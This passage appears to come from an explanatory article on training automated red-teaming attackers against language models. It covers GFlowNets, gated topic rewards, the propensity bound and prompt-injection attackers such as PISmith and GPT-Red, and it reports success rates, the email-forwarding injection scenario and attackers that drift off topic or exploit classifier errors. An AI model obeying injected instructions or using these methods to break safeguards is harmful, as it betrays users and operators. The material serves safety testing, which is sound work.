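The program learns the number Z during training. The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(x) equals R(x)/Z. The loss can be computed on any prompt, whichever version of the attacker wrote it, so the program can store earlier successes and train on them again. Many reinforcement-learning methods can train only on prompts from the current version of the attacker.

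Papers on GFlowNets often contrast them with methods that maximise reward. The contrast is less sharp when those methods include a KL penalty, because their ideal attacker is then also a distribution over many prompts. The methods still differ in how close training gets to that ideal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a standard reinforcement-learning attacker with a KL penalty ended up writing almost the same prompt every time.

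Even for a GFlowNet, the balance between toxicity and likelihood is hard to set. Lee and colleagues print three grammatical prompts with almost the same toxicity score, whose values for log ref(x)^(1/γ) are −83, −88 and −26. The ideal attacker would write the third more than 10²⁴ times as often as the first. Length accounts for about a third of the gap between their log values, since the third prompt has ten words and the first has seventeen. At the third prompt's average per word, seventeen words would come to −44. If β is too small, however, the attacker drifts towards high-perplexity prompts that exploit errors in the toxicity classifier.

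Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected the prompts from GFlowNet training that passed a minimum for both toxicity and likelihood, then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate them, weighting every prompt equally. The second stage took about two hours, and the first took almost two days. The following success rates are for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and tested on both it and other models.

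| Attacker | Gemma 2B (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, no training | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| Curiosity-driven method | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet and second stage | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

Against Gemma, the plain GFlowNet did worse than an untrained model prompted with five examples. The second stage improved the results, but it no longer samples in proportion to R(x). It treats all prompts that meet the minimums for likelihood and toxicity equally, however far they exceed them. The likelihood minimum works like DiveR-CT's limit on gibberish, except that it applies to every training prompt rather than to the average.

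The prompts were also useful for defence. Lee and colleagues retrained a separate version of Gemma to refuse each method's prompts. The version retrained on the two-stage attacker's prompts gave toxic replies to 3.75 per cent of that attacker's new prompts, compared with 81 to 92 per cent for the other versions.

### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues start from the same training loss but use the average of the judge's probability instead of the average of its logarithm. Their target distribution is

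ref(x) · exp( E[t] / β )

This puts a smaller penalty on prompts that rarely work. With β at 1, it favours a prompt with a toxicity score of 0.9 over an equally likely one with a score of 0.01 by a factor of 2.4. In Lee and colleagues' version, the factor would be 90.

The more important change is training the target to refuse the prompts found so far. After each update, the program also resets the attacker to the pretrained model and empties its store of earlier prompts, so that the attacker doesn't return to the same subjects. Variety levelled off after five rounds, and the extra training added about 6 per cent to the running time.

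Yun and colleagues found that the GFlowNet attacker scored well on the usual measure of variety, which compares prompts by similarity of meaning, even though its prompts were concentrated in a few categories of harm. They therefore also counted how often two prompts fell into different categories, and Active Attacks did clearly better on that measure. When they retrained four small models on the prompts Active Attacks found, the models resisted 99.7 per cent of the attacks from all the methods they tested, compared with 91.0 per cent after retraining on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts.

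The prompts from a run of Active Attacks are no longer a sample from one posterior, though, because each round attacks a different version of the target. A failure that accounts for nearly all the bad replies in practice might fill only one round out of five. The method gives a developer a fuller list of failures but little information about which ones matter most.

A reference likelihood in the reward doesn't rule out gibberish either. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that GFlowNets are prone to unstable training and mode collapse, and that noisy rewards in red-teaming make the collapse worse. Their version compares prompts in pairs to avoid estimating Z. If π(x) equals R(x)/Z for both prompts, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. They also add a "fluency stabilizer", because an attacker could otherwise get stuck writing gibberish.

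### The propensity bound

All these methods need some successes to learn from. If a target gives a certain answer once in a million replies, nearly every prompt gets zero reward and the attacker can't tell which ones came closest. Li and colleagues' elicitation reward avoids this problem for exact strings, because p(y | x) can be computed even when it is tiny. It can't do the same for a behaviour that many different replies could show, because there are too many probabilities to add up.

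Transluce's answer, from June 2025, is the propensity bound. It takes replies from a proposal model q, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target does, and corrects for how unlikely the target would have been to write them. In the notation of Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, the reward for prompt x and a reply y from q is

λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

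S is the judge's score, which in their version runs from −100 for a complete miss to 0 for a full match. On average, this reward is never higher than

log Σ p(y | x) · exp( λ · S(x, y) )

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The exponential is 1 for a full match and practically zero for a clear miss, so the sum is close to the probability that the target shows the behaviour. The reward is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability.

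Suppose one prompt elicits the behaviour once in a million replies and another once in a hundred thousand. A batch of 64 replies from the target to each prompt would almost certainly include no success. If the proposal model writes exactly as the target does when it shows the behaviour, the propensity bound is −13.8 for the first prompt and −11.5 for the second, so the attacker can learn to prefer the second. A worse proposal model makes the bound looser. If each token of a 200-token reply has a log-probability 0.1 higher under the proposal model than under the target, the reward falls by 20, far more than the difference of 2.3 between the two prompts.

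Burzyński and colleagues tested the bound against two open models, Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on requests for instructions to make chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. They compared it with training the attacker directly against the target and with their own method, which trains the attacker on a series of modified targets that refuse more and more often.

When each attacker had a single behaviour to elicit, the propensity bound had measurable success in one of twelve cases, where its success rate was 10 per cent. The researchers' own method had the highest average success rate in all twelve. The attacker trained with the bound often still refused to write attacks at the end of training. Starting from an attacker that no longer refused helped in only one run out of three. The bound was also sensitive to its settings. In a sweep on one behaviour, one combination gave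 a success rate of 20 per cent, another less than 1 per cent and the rest zero.

With eight behaviours in training at once, the bound did best. These are the average success rates on 39 behaviours that the attackers had not seen in training:

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target | 7.0 | 56.4 |
| Series of modified targets | 44.2 | 54.3 |
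| Propensity bound | 60.0 | 62.8 |

A likely reason is that some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, so the attacker can learn from the easy ones first.

Burzyński and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty in their own method. Success scores were similar for weights from 0 to 1, but at 0, the output of two of the three attackers lost almost all its randomness. A developer who looked only at success would therefore have seen no reason to keep the penalty.

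The propensity bound doesn't address the wording of the prompt, so realism has to come from elsewhere. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce says the attackers in the original work write realistic natural-language prompts. But in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the method, Transluce's Schwettmann points out that such attackers learn which situations might produce a behaviour, not how likely those situations are in the real world. Transluce proposes measuring behaviour on real user data where available, and is building simulated users for comparisons between models.

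### WeirdChat

In July 2026, Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of such failures. It contains over 175,000 annotated transcripts from six open-weight models, covering more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour. Each transcript starts from a single user message. In one, a user who has spent three hours scrubbing a kitchen floor asks for a good grout cleaner, and the model gives advice and then makes a sexual advance.

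They used two kinds of search. One has access to the model's internals and evolves prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk. Both can exploit gaps in the judge's instructions. An early judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. For each behaviour, people reviewed the transcripts the search found, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels.

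A single prompt rarely recurs word for word, so Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns. They then sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours occur in 1 per cent of replies and others in almost all of them. These estimates matter because a search that tries enough prompts will also turn up flukes.

These rates estimate p(y | x). A developer who wants to know how many people a failure will affect also needs p(x), measured on real users. A question that one user in a thousand asks, and that the model fails 1 per cent of the time, causes ten times as many failures as a question that the model always fails but only one user in a million asks. WeirdChat instead ranks its entries by how surprising or dangerous a language model judges them to be. Many of its prompts read like ordinary messages, but some don't. The one that made DeepSeek-V4-Flash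 answer an English question in Russian sets out a lifeboat dilemma in bullet points between markup tags, which looks more like a developer's template than something a user would type into a chat window.

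## Rewards that keep the attacker on its assigned topic

An investigator agent tries to elicit one particular answer, so it earns little reward for a different one. Most attackers instead start from a goal described in words, such as getting a recipe assistant to give dangerous advice about nut allergies, and they can earn reward by drifting towards an easier request. A gibberish classifier won't prevent this drift, because the easier request can be in perfect English.

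Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, deliberately produced an extreme case. Their attacker writes a series of messages to the target, and in one experiment they rewarded it whenever the target didn't refuse. The attacker learned to ask for harmless things, such as lessons in writing algorithms. The targets never refused, but a judge that compared the replies with the original harmful requests counted no successes.

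Feng and colleagues call this problem intent drift. It also affects attack methods that involve no training. When they ran one called ActorAttack on a standard set of harmful requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered without refusing 88.3 per cent of the time, but the stricter judge counted only 6.5 per cent of the attacks as successes. One conversation meant to produce a tutorial on identity theft ended with a question about how a famous fraudster had influenced modern security practices.

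The target's replies can also cause drift. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that attackers trained with a common algorithm asked more and more safe questions towards the end of failed conversations, apparently because the target's warnings and refusals had led them off topic. Feng and colleagues' attacker avoids this by writing all its messages before it sees any reply.

### A score with a gate

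*Learning to Attack and Defend*, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2026, instead lets the attacker read each reply and relies on the reward to keep the attacker on topic. The method, AdvGRPO, uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attack with others written for the same objective. AdvGRPO can also train the attacker and target alternately.

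Another language model, GPT-4.1, scores each prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the objective (f), compliance with the strategy in the attacker's instructions (c), and coherence and fluency (h). The prompt reward is

f · (c + h) / 200

Dividing by 200 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because f multiplies everything else, the reward is close to zero whenever f is, however good the other scores are.

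Suppose the objective is to get unsafe allergy advice from the recipe assistant, and the strategy is to pose as a busy parent. One prompt is a charming request for a birthday menu card, and the other is a clumsy question about whether marzipan is safe for a child who can't eat nuts.

| Prompt | f | c | h | Plain sum, (f + c + h)/30 | Gated, f · (c + h)/200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu card | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.095 |
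| Marzipan question | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The menu card's reward is slightly higher under the sum, but under the gate the marzipan question's reward is nearly five times the menu card's. The gate also changes which improvements raise the reward most. One point less for fluency would lower the menu card's reward by only 0.005, while one point more for faithfulness would raise it by 0.095.

The formula keeps prompts on topic much better than it keeps them fluent. Because it adds c and h, a completely incoherent prompt that somehow kept to its objective and strategy would still earn 0.5. Multiplying all three scores and dividing by 1,000 would reduce that reward to zero, but the marzipan question would then earn 0.216 and the menu card 0.09, so a clumsy prompt on the right subject would lose much of its advantage.

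The target's reply gets a score of the same form, alignment with the objective times the sum of harmfulness and detail, so an off-topic prompt usually scores low on both the prompt and the reply. The separate prompt reward matters most early in training, when nearly every attack fails and the reply scores are all close to zero.

### What the gate can't veto

AdvGRPO normalizes these rewards before using them. For each objective, it takes a group of attacks (eight when each attack is a single message) and measures each kind of reward in standard deviations above or below the group's average. It then adds the results, weighting the reply reward by 1 and the prompt reward by 0.5, and rescales the totals across the batch.

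If seven prompts in a group resemble the marzipan question and the eighth is the menu card, the menu card scores 2.65 standard deviations from the average under either formula. As long as the other seven score the same, this distance is always the square root of seven, however large the gap in scores. The plain sum puts the menu card above the average, so training makes it more common. The gate's main effect here is to reverse the ranking, which puts the menu card below the average.

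The gate works inside each score, but the two scores are added, so an accurate judge of prompts can't make up for a judge of replies that gives high scores to the wrong replies. If the judge mistakenly gives a high reply score to the menu card and to nothing else in the group, the reply contributes +2.65 and the prompt −1.32, and training still favours the menu card.

That mistake does happen. In the study of financial guardrails, Liu and colleagues searched a log of attacks for successes that their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, might have credited to the wrong objective. One of them reviewed 274 such cases by hand and found that the attack had missed its objective in every one. They only chose cases that looked suspicious, so the number doesn't show how common the error is.

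AdvGRPO also has a fixed rule against a different kind of drift, in which the attacker starts carrying out the harmful request itself instead of asking the target to. The developers found this common in training on longer conversations. If a prompt contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks, headings or numbered lists, its prompt reward is set to zero. The rule would be a poor fit for testing a coding assistant, because real users often paste code.

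### Results, and the missing ablation

The developers trained attackers against GPT-4.1 and tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A separate classifier checked whether each reply was both harmful and relevant to the request, so drifting off topic shouldn't raise the attackers' scores.

| Attacker | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, one message | 29.0 | 69.5 |
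| Qwen2.5 7B, several messages | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, one message | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, several messages | 60.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B with written reasoning, one message | 0.5 | 71.0 |

It isn't clear how much the prompt reward contributed, because the ablation study doesn't remove the faithfulness, strategy or coherence scores. The study removes the separate scaling of each reward, the ten-step alternation between attacker and target, and the attacker's head start, and measures how safe the target becomes.

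The best evidence for gating on the topic comes from Feng and colleagues, whose reward for the final reply has almost the same form:

½ · alignment · (risk + detail)

Without the alignment factor, average success against three targets fell from 67.5 to 50.4 per cent, even though the targets refused less often. The attacker had moved towards requests that the targets were more likely to answer. It still succeeded about half the time, perhaps because its instructions already told it to ask for the same thing in a different way.

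Their method doesn't score the attacker's prompts for topic or fluency. It only checks that the program can parse the attacker's output. In AdvGRPO's tests against GPT-4.1, a 14-billion-parameter version of this attacker reached 84.5 per cent on HarmBench, compared with AdvGRPO's 91.0. On AdvBench, which supplied both methods' training requests, it reached 92.5 per cent, compared with AdvGRPO's 90.0. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute either gap to the prompt reward, but a gate on the reply alone can evidently keep an attacker on topic quite well.

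The coherence score has not been tested directly either, and one result suggests it is weak. AdvGRPO's developers added an entropy bonus to make the attacks more varied. At one setting, the bonus raised variety a little and lowered the attack success rate from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent. When the bonus was set 50 per cent higher, the attacker's output became incoherent, even though coherence was part of its reward.

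Without the bonus, the attacker stayed coherent but put nearly every request into the same kind of fictional story. None of the three scores discourages this repetition, since the same kind of story can score well on faithfulness, compliance and fluency every time. The scores also don't measure realism.

### A separate reward for each goal

OpenAI's 2024 paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward meant to tie each attack to its own goal. A language model writes many goals, each with a matching criterion. For the goal of persuading the user to exercise daily, the criterion is that the reply urges daily exercise. A grader then answers yes or no to whether the target's reply meets the criterion, and the reward is the probability the grader gives to "yes".

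The attacker is also given an example attack for each goal, and its reward is higher when its prompt is closer in meaning to that example. The program measures similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, then passes it through an S-shaped curve, so a similarity of 0.75 gives a reward of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.85 gives 0.73. Unlike the yes-or-no question, which applies only to the reply, this check applies only to the prompt.

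Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards for success, similarity, variety and length because they found that this best stops the attacker from neglecting any of them. In their experiments on harmful content, however, the attacker could ignore its goal because the success reward averaged the score for a question specific to that goal with a general harm score from OpenAI's moderation system.

| Training method | Success by general harm score (%) | Success by assigned goal (%) |
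|---|---|---|
| General harm score only | 96 | 0 |
| Curiosity-driven method | 69 | 1 |
| Goal question and similarity, one attack per goal | 89 | 15 |
| The same, with a series of attacks per goal | 86 | 3 |

Averaging the harm and goal scores can reward an off-topic attack more than an on-topic one. Suppose an attack on the assigned goal satisfies both graders 30 per cent of the time and neither otherwise, while an off-topic attack satisfies the harm grader 95 per cent of the time but never satisfies the goal grader. Averaging the two scores gives 0.30 for the on-topic attack and 0.475 for the off-topic one. Multiplying them gives 0.30 and zero. Beutel and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could have multiplied the scores, but they report no test of it.

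The drop from 15 to 3 per cent may have a similar cause. When the attacker writes a series of attacks for one goal, the similarity reward applies only to the first. Later attacks earn reward for differing from the earlier ones, which is easy to do by changing the subject. One version of the method therefore removes the part of each attack's numerical representation that encodes the goal, so that only differences in style count. This removes the reward for changing the subject but adds no penalty for it, and goal success stayed at 3 per cent.

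In an ablation with one run per setting, training on the goal question alone produced attacks about as repetitive as training on the harm score did, while the similarity reward made them clearly more varied. However, the surest way to score well on similarity is to copy the example. In the printed samples, the attacker trained without the series wrote nearly the same thing on every attempt and followed the example closely.

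The goal question worked better for prompt injection, where it was the only measure of success. Goal success rose from 2 per cent before training to between 32 and 42 per cent afterwards.

### An attacker that takes any goal

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) aimed to build an attacker that works on goals it has never seen. Its instructions contain a general goal, a specific example of that goal and a way of disguising the request. A larger model writes the examples and disguises in advance. It also turns each general goal into five yes-or-no questions, which a judge uses to decide whether the target's reply achieved the goal. A successful attack gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets 0, and output that the program can't parse gets −0.2.

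This reward does not score the prompt's topic or fluency, and its questions cover only the general goal. If the instructions specify one kind of insult and the attacker obtains another, the attack still counts as a success. Unlike AdvGRPO, which holds the attacker to a particular request, this method holds it only to a category.

On the 15 goals used in training, the average success rate rose from 33.9 to 85 per cent. On six new goals, mostly about code, it rose from 20.9 to 29.4 per cent, and another version of the attacker reached 37.8 per cent. Padmakumar and colleagues measured success on the new goals with rule-based detectors that the attacker had never trained on, so it couldn't have learned to exploit their errors.

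In earlier experiments, the researchers trained an attacker for a single goal, malware, with a detector that checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes". Targets usually replied with some code, which the detector counted as a success. The researchers saw no significant cases of this after they switched to many goals, detailed instructions and the generated questions.

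A goal can also change before it reaches the attacker. Some of the new goals had a success rate of zero both before and after training because the model that prepared the instructions had altered the goals. In one case, the detector checked for an image with a particular kind of web address, but the instructions didn't make clear that the address had to belong to an image. The attacker pursued the goal it was given, so a faithfulness score based on the same instructions would have been high.

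### Gates on variety, and a looser check

*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rewards variety only among prompts that match their assigned goal. In a warm-up stage that doesn't involve the target, a small classifier decides whether each prompt matches. A matching prompt earns 1, plus up to 1 more for differing from the other matching prompts in its group. A prompt that doesn't match earns nothing. Without this condition, the attacker could score highly for variety by going off topic.

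Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a much looser check. In their system, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless starting prompt. It earns a fixed bonus if a harmful prompt stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless, and loses the same amount otherwise, so it can change the subject without penalty. When they trained the attacker against a target that didn't change, its rewrites of 1,000 different prompts converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. A harmful rewrite on any of these themes could earn the full bonus, whatever the harmful original was about.

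| System | What the check compares with the goal | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | Each prompt, and each reply | Multiplies within each score; the scores are then added |
| SEMA | The final reply | Multiplies |
| OpenAI, harmful content | The reply, and the prompt's similarity to an example | Goal question averaged with general harm; similarity multiplies |
| General-purpose attacker | The reply, by general goal only | Decides success |
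| Jailbreak-R1, warm-up | The prompt | Required for any reward |
| Self-RedTeam | Whether the prompt is still harmful or harmless | Adds or subtracts a fixed amount |

Checking whether the prompt is on topic gives the attacker a training signal even when every attack fails, but the check can misjudge an indirect approach. Feng and colleagues note that a moderate shift towards harmless subjects sometimes helps an attack, and that a final message can look innocent unless the judge has read the earlier ones. AdvGRPO's judge therefore reads all the prompts in a conversation together. Checking the reply avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how the attacker obtained the reply.

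### What the checks may throw away

A language model scoring coherence may mark down prompts written the way people type. If a prompt scores 9 for faithfulness and 8 for strategy, lowering its coherence score from 9 to 3 because of slang and misspellings cuts its AdvGRPO reward from 0.77 to 0.50. The prompt still earns some reward, but it ranks below tidier versions of the same request in almost every comparison, so training should gradually remove that way of writing.

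None of these studies measures this drawback. The AdvGRPO paper doesn't compare the judge's coherence scores with human ratings or report how the judge scores dialect, second-language English or other languages. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explicitly train or test attacks in languages other than English, although some of the suggested disguises involve switching language. When AdvGRPO trains the target, a reply to an English objective scores zero if more than 30 per cent of its letters are non-Latin. This rule stops the target from evading the judge by changing language, but it would also penalise a correct translation into Russian.

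The bank's study measures how often a strict check rejects valid attacks, though its check is for required personal data, not topic. The attacker may disguise the data with unusual characters, which can cause a verifier to miss it. On 800 of the attacker's own prompts, the worst verifier wrongly rejected 19 per cent of the valid attacks and the best rejected 3 per cent. The best also let through fewer invalid attacks, 2.5 per cent compared with 5 per cent. The valid attacks that a poor verifier rejects are presumably those with more inventive disguises, which a tester would most want to keep.

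A strict topic gate can also discard real failures that nobody was looking for. If a recipe assistant reveals a stranger's phone number when the attacker was seeking allergy advice, the attack has missed its goal, but the developer would still want to know. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how common such failures are. With one attack per goal, 89 per cent of attacks drew content that the moderation system flagged and 15 per cent met their goal, so at least 74 per cent drew flagged content without meeting it. Many of these were probably variations on a few attacks, and Beutel and colleagues didn't count how many distinct faults they exposed.

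The bank's review of 274 misattributed successes could have provided such a count, but the reviewer recorded only that each attack had missed its objective, not whether the reply broke some other rule. A developer can keep the attacker on topic without losing these findings, since a program can withhold the reward for an off-topic failure and still save the transcript for someone to read.

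## Prompt-injection attackers trained without a KL penalty

Most of the attackers described so far write what a chatbot's user might type. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the morning's email, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent receives both the user's request and the hidden instruction as text, and it may obey the wrong one. OpenAI also uses the term for direct attacks, in which a user writes a message meant to override the developer's rules.

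Some developers of prompt-injection attackers have dropped the KL penalty because they see no reason for an attacker to write like an ordinary language model.

### Realism when the author is an attacker

If p(x) is the share of ordinary users' messages that consist of prompt x, and f(x) is the chance that the target fails on it, the overall failure rate is

Σ p(x) · f(x)

A prompt that nobody sends adds nothing to this sum. But an attacker can choose the prompt, so the developer has to worry about

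max f(x), over all x in A

where A is the set of texts the attacker could get in front of the system. How often people write x no longer matters. If a fluent injection works 5 per cent of the time and a garbled one 60 per cent, a competent attacker will send the garbled one, to thousands of inboxes if necessary. A tester who allows only fluent text is searching part of A, and the maximum over a part can't exceed the maximum over the whole. The fluency constraint can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

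Realism still matters under this worst-case argument, but it now concerns what is in A. For example, a stranger can send an email but can't edit the user's own instructions to the agent. Fluency matters only if the system filters out text that isn't fluent, and then the tester can include that filter in the test.

The argument also concerns the best attack that exists, which a limited search may not find. A training run can try only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so staying close to readable language might lead it to a strong attack sooner, even if a stronger one exists among unreadable texts.

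An attacker may also want the user not to notice the attack. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) therefore reward their attacker for a successful injection and, where measurable, for letting the agent finish the user's task. One small OpenAI model completed 90 per cent of its users' tasks with the attacks present and 80 per cent without them. The attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. A fluency score doesn't measure this kind of stealth, because it depends on what the agent does.

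### Splitting the KL penalty in two

*PISmith*, which researchers at Pennsylvania State University published in March 2026, makes the case against the KL penalty by separating it into two parts:

KL(π ‖ ref) = −H(π) + H(π, ref)

H(π) is the attacker's entropy, −E[log π(x)], which is high when its prompts are varied. H(π, ref) is the cross-entropy, −E[log ref(x)], which is high when the reference model assigns low probability to those prompts. The next table compares three hypothetical attackers, using natural logarithms.

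| What the attacker writes | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, with reference probability 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| A thousand such prompts, equally often | 7 | 46 | 39 |
| A million prompts, each with reference probability 10⁻⁴⁰ | 14 | 92 | 78 |

The KL penalty is largest for the third attacker, whose prompts are the least like ordinary text. An entropy bonus without the cross-entropy term would favour that attacker over the other two.

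PISmith keeps the entropy part. A strong defence blocks nearly every early attempt, so the attacker has very few successes and starts to copy them. Its output becomes more uniform, which makes it less likely to find other attacks that work, and training stalls. Rewarding entropy counteracts this by encouraging more varied output.

They object to the cross-entropy part, because it pulls the attacker towards a general-purpose model that knows nothing about effective attacks. When developers train a chatbot, staying close to a well-behaved model helps to prevent it from exploiting errors in the reward. An attacker, they argue, has to move a long way from its starting point to succeed. They therefore minimise

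reinforcement-learning loss − β · H(π)

The removed cross-entropy term also protects fluency. Divided by the length of the text, it is the log-perplexity under the reference model, so it works much like ASTPrompter's likelihood term. Without it, the ideal attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to exp(R(x)/β), so a readable prompt and a string of noise are equally probable if they work equally well.

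The developers guard against part of this danger by switching off the entropy bonus whenever entropy reaches 0.5. Without that limit, the bonus would push the attacker into incoherent text while almost every attack is failing, because the reward then gives it little to learn from. If they measure entropy per token, as is usual, 0.5 is equivalent to choosing among about 1.6 equally likely tokens at each step. Random tokens would have an entropy of about 10.8, so the bonus stops long before the output resembles noise.

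The weight β also falls steadily as the average reward rises, from 0.01 when every attack fails to 0.001 by the time half of them succeed. A separate change makes the attacker learn up to five times as much from each success when successes are rare.

### What the ablation leaves out

The developers tested each component against an 8-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections. Their attacker, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned from 100 question-answering examples. The results are single-attempt success rates averaged over thirteen benchmarks.

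| Version | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Extra weight on successes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | No | Yes | Yes | 87 |
| Without the extra weight | No | Yes | No | 57 |
| Without the entropy bonus | No | No | Yes | 9 |
| Standard training | Yes | No | No | 5 |

Fixed, hand-written attacks succeeded 4 to 7 per cent of the time on the same benchmarks. A developer who tested only with these attacks would have thought the target fairly safe.

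The entropy bonus clearly matters a great deal. But no version combines the KL penalty with the other two components, so the table doesn't show whether the penalty is harmful. The last two rows suggest that removing it helps little by itself, since removing it and adding the extra weight together raised success by only four percentage points. The results support the developers' argument about exploration much more than their argument about the reference model.

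An earlier study, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), provides the missing test. It trained a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer and varied only the weight on the KL penalty. Larger weights consistently gave lower rewards. With a weight of zero, the attacker earned nearly the maximum reward, but even at 0.01 it converged to a noticeably worse solution. So the penalty can reduce success, at least when it keeps the attacker close to a general-purpose model.

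Dropping the KL penalty has also become common outside red-teaming. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes that train AI agents without it. In one that Lambert helped develop, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set the penalty's weight to zero.

### Why the prompts can stay readable

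The PISmith paper reports no perplexity, grammar score, human rating or other measure of how natural the attacks are. Two people checked 200 cases, but only to confirm that the judge had scored the target's replies correctly. Raising the entropy cap from 0.5 to 1 lowered attack success from 87 to 78 per cent. The developers attribute the drop to less coherent attacks, but they did not measure coherence.

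The attacks they print are mostly grammatical, though repetitive. One is a long, surreal story that no reader would mistake for a genuine message. In most of the tests, the attacker is told to write a paragraph that connects smoothly with the surrounding text, which may have helped keep its output readable.

Wen and colleagues measured fluency coarsely, with a perplexity filter. It flagged none of their attacker's prompts, compared with 85 per cent of those from a gradient-based search. They didn't reward fluency, and they attribute the result to starting from a pretrained language model, much as Li and colleagues do for their investigators.

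Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a mathematical reason why a model's starting point has such a lasting effect. Reinforcement learning samples text that the model already finds likely, then makes the successful samples more probable. Let π₀ be the starting model and S the set of prompts that work. Of all the attackers that always succeed, the one closest to π₀ in KL divergence is

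π(x) = π₀(x) / π₀(S), for x in S

where π₀(S) is the share of the starting model's prompts that work. This attacker writes like the starting model but leaves out the failures. Its divergence from π₀ is −log π₀(S), so if one prompt in a thousand works at the start, the divergence is only about 7. For comparison, turning an ordinary twenty-token prompt into noise added about 120 to the divergence in the first section's example.

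Two equally successful prompts keep the relative odds they had at the start of training, as they do with a KL penalty, so a readable prompt stays far more likely than a gibberish one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training without a KL penalty converges to the successful model closest to the starting model, among those the network can represent, when the reward is success-or-failure and certain other conditions hold.

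Real attackers don't meet those conditions exactly. They learn from small samples, and an entropy bonus like PISmith's makes successful prompts more equally likely. Wen and colleagues also needed a rule that the attacker earned no reward unless it enclosed its prompt in special markers. Without the rule, the output became very long and repetitive, and sometimes turned into gibberish.

With added rewards for variety, the attacker learned to change the case of letters or to put irrelevant questions in front of the same basic attack. Its success rate stayed at 97 per cent or above. Starting from a pretrained model therefore does little to keep prompts natural once odd prompts earn more reward, as the curiosity-driven attackers also showed.

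The task may also favour readable text. An injection usually has to specify an action, such as whom to email or how much to pay, and random tokens are unlikely to convey that. In many tests, a program can check whether the agent took the action, so nonsense is less likely to be scored as a success by mistake than it is with a toxicity classifier. However, PISmith's main benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

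A KL penalty doesn't guarantee natural prompts either. Chen and colleagues used one to stabilise training, but the same odd word recurs in some of their attacker's most widely effective texts. One such pattern worked on up to 70 combinations of user task and injected goal against a single model. They trace the pattern to examples in the attacker's instructions. If the reference model receives the same instructions, it presumably also assigns the word a fairly high probability, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

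### GPT-Red's rules

The GPT-Red paper describes limits on where an attack can go and what form it can take, but mentions no KL penalty, perplexity term or gibberish classifier. GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the original text it will alter, and the program inserts its attack at a fixed point. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool output it replaces. An image that replaces a real document must preserve the facts the agent needs for the user's task.

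OpenAI also trained GPT-Red to get harmful answers out of chatbots in conversation. The checks for those tasks reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation, but the paper describes no such rule for prompt injection. This fits the worst-case argument, since a stranger planting text in a web page doesn't have to sound like a user.

Two other choices may have helped keep GPT-Red's writing coherent, though the paper doesn't test this. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training included ordinary tasks meant to preserve skills such as following instructions.

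The attacks varied largely because the attacker trained against many targets with different strengths. In preliminary runs with a single target, it often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. With many targets, it learned to look for each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Unlike an entropy bonus or a novelty reward, training against many targets gives the attacker no direct incentive to write strange text.

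### What its attacks came to look like

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. Later attacks were longer and more elaborate. Some blended into the search result or file around them, and some imitated the target's reasoning.

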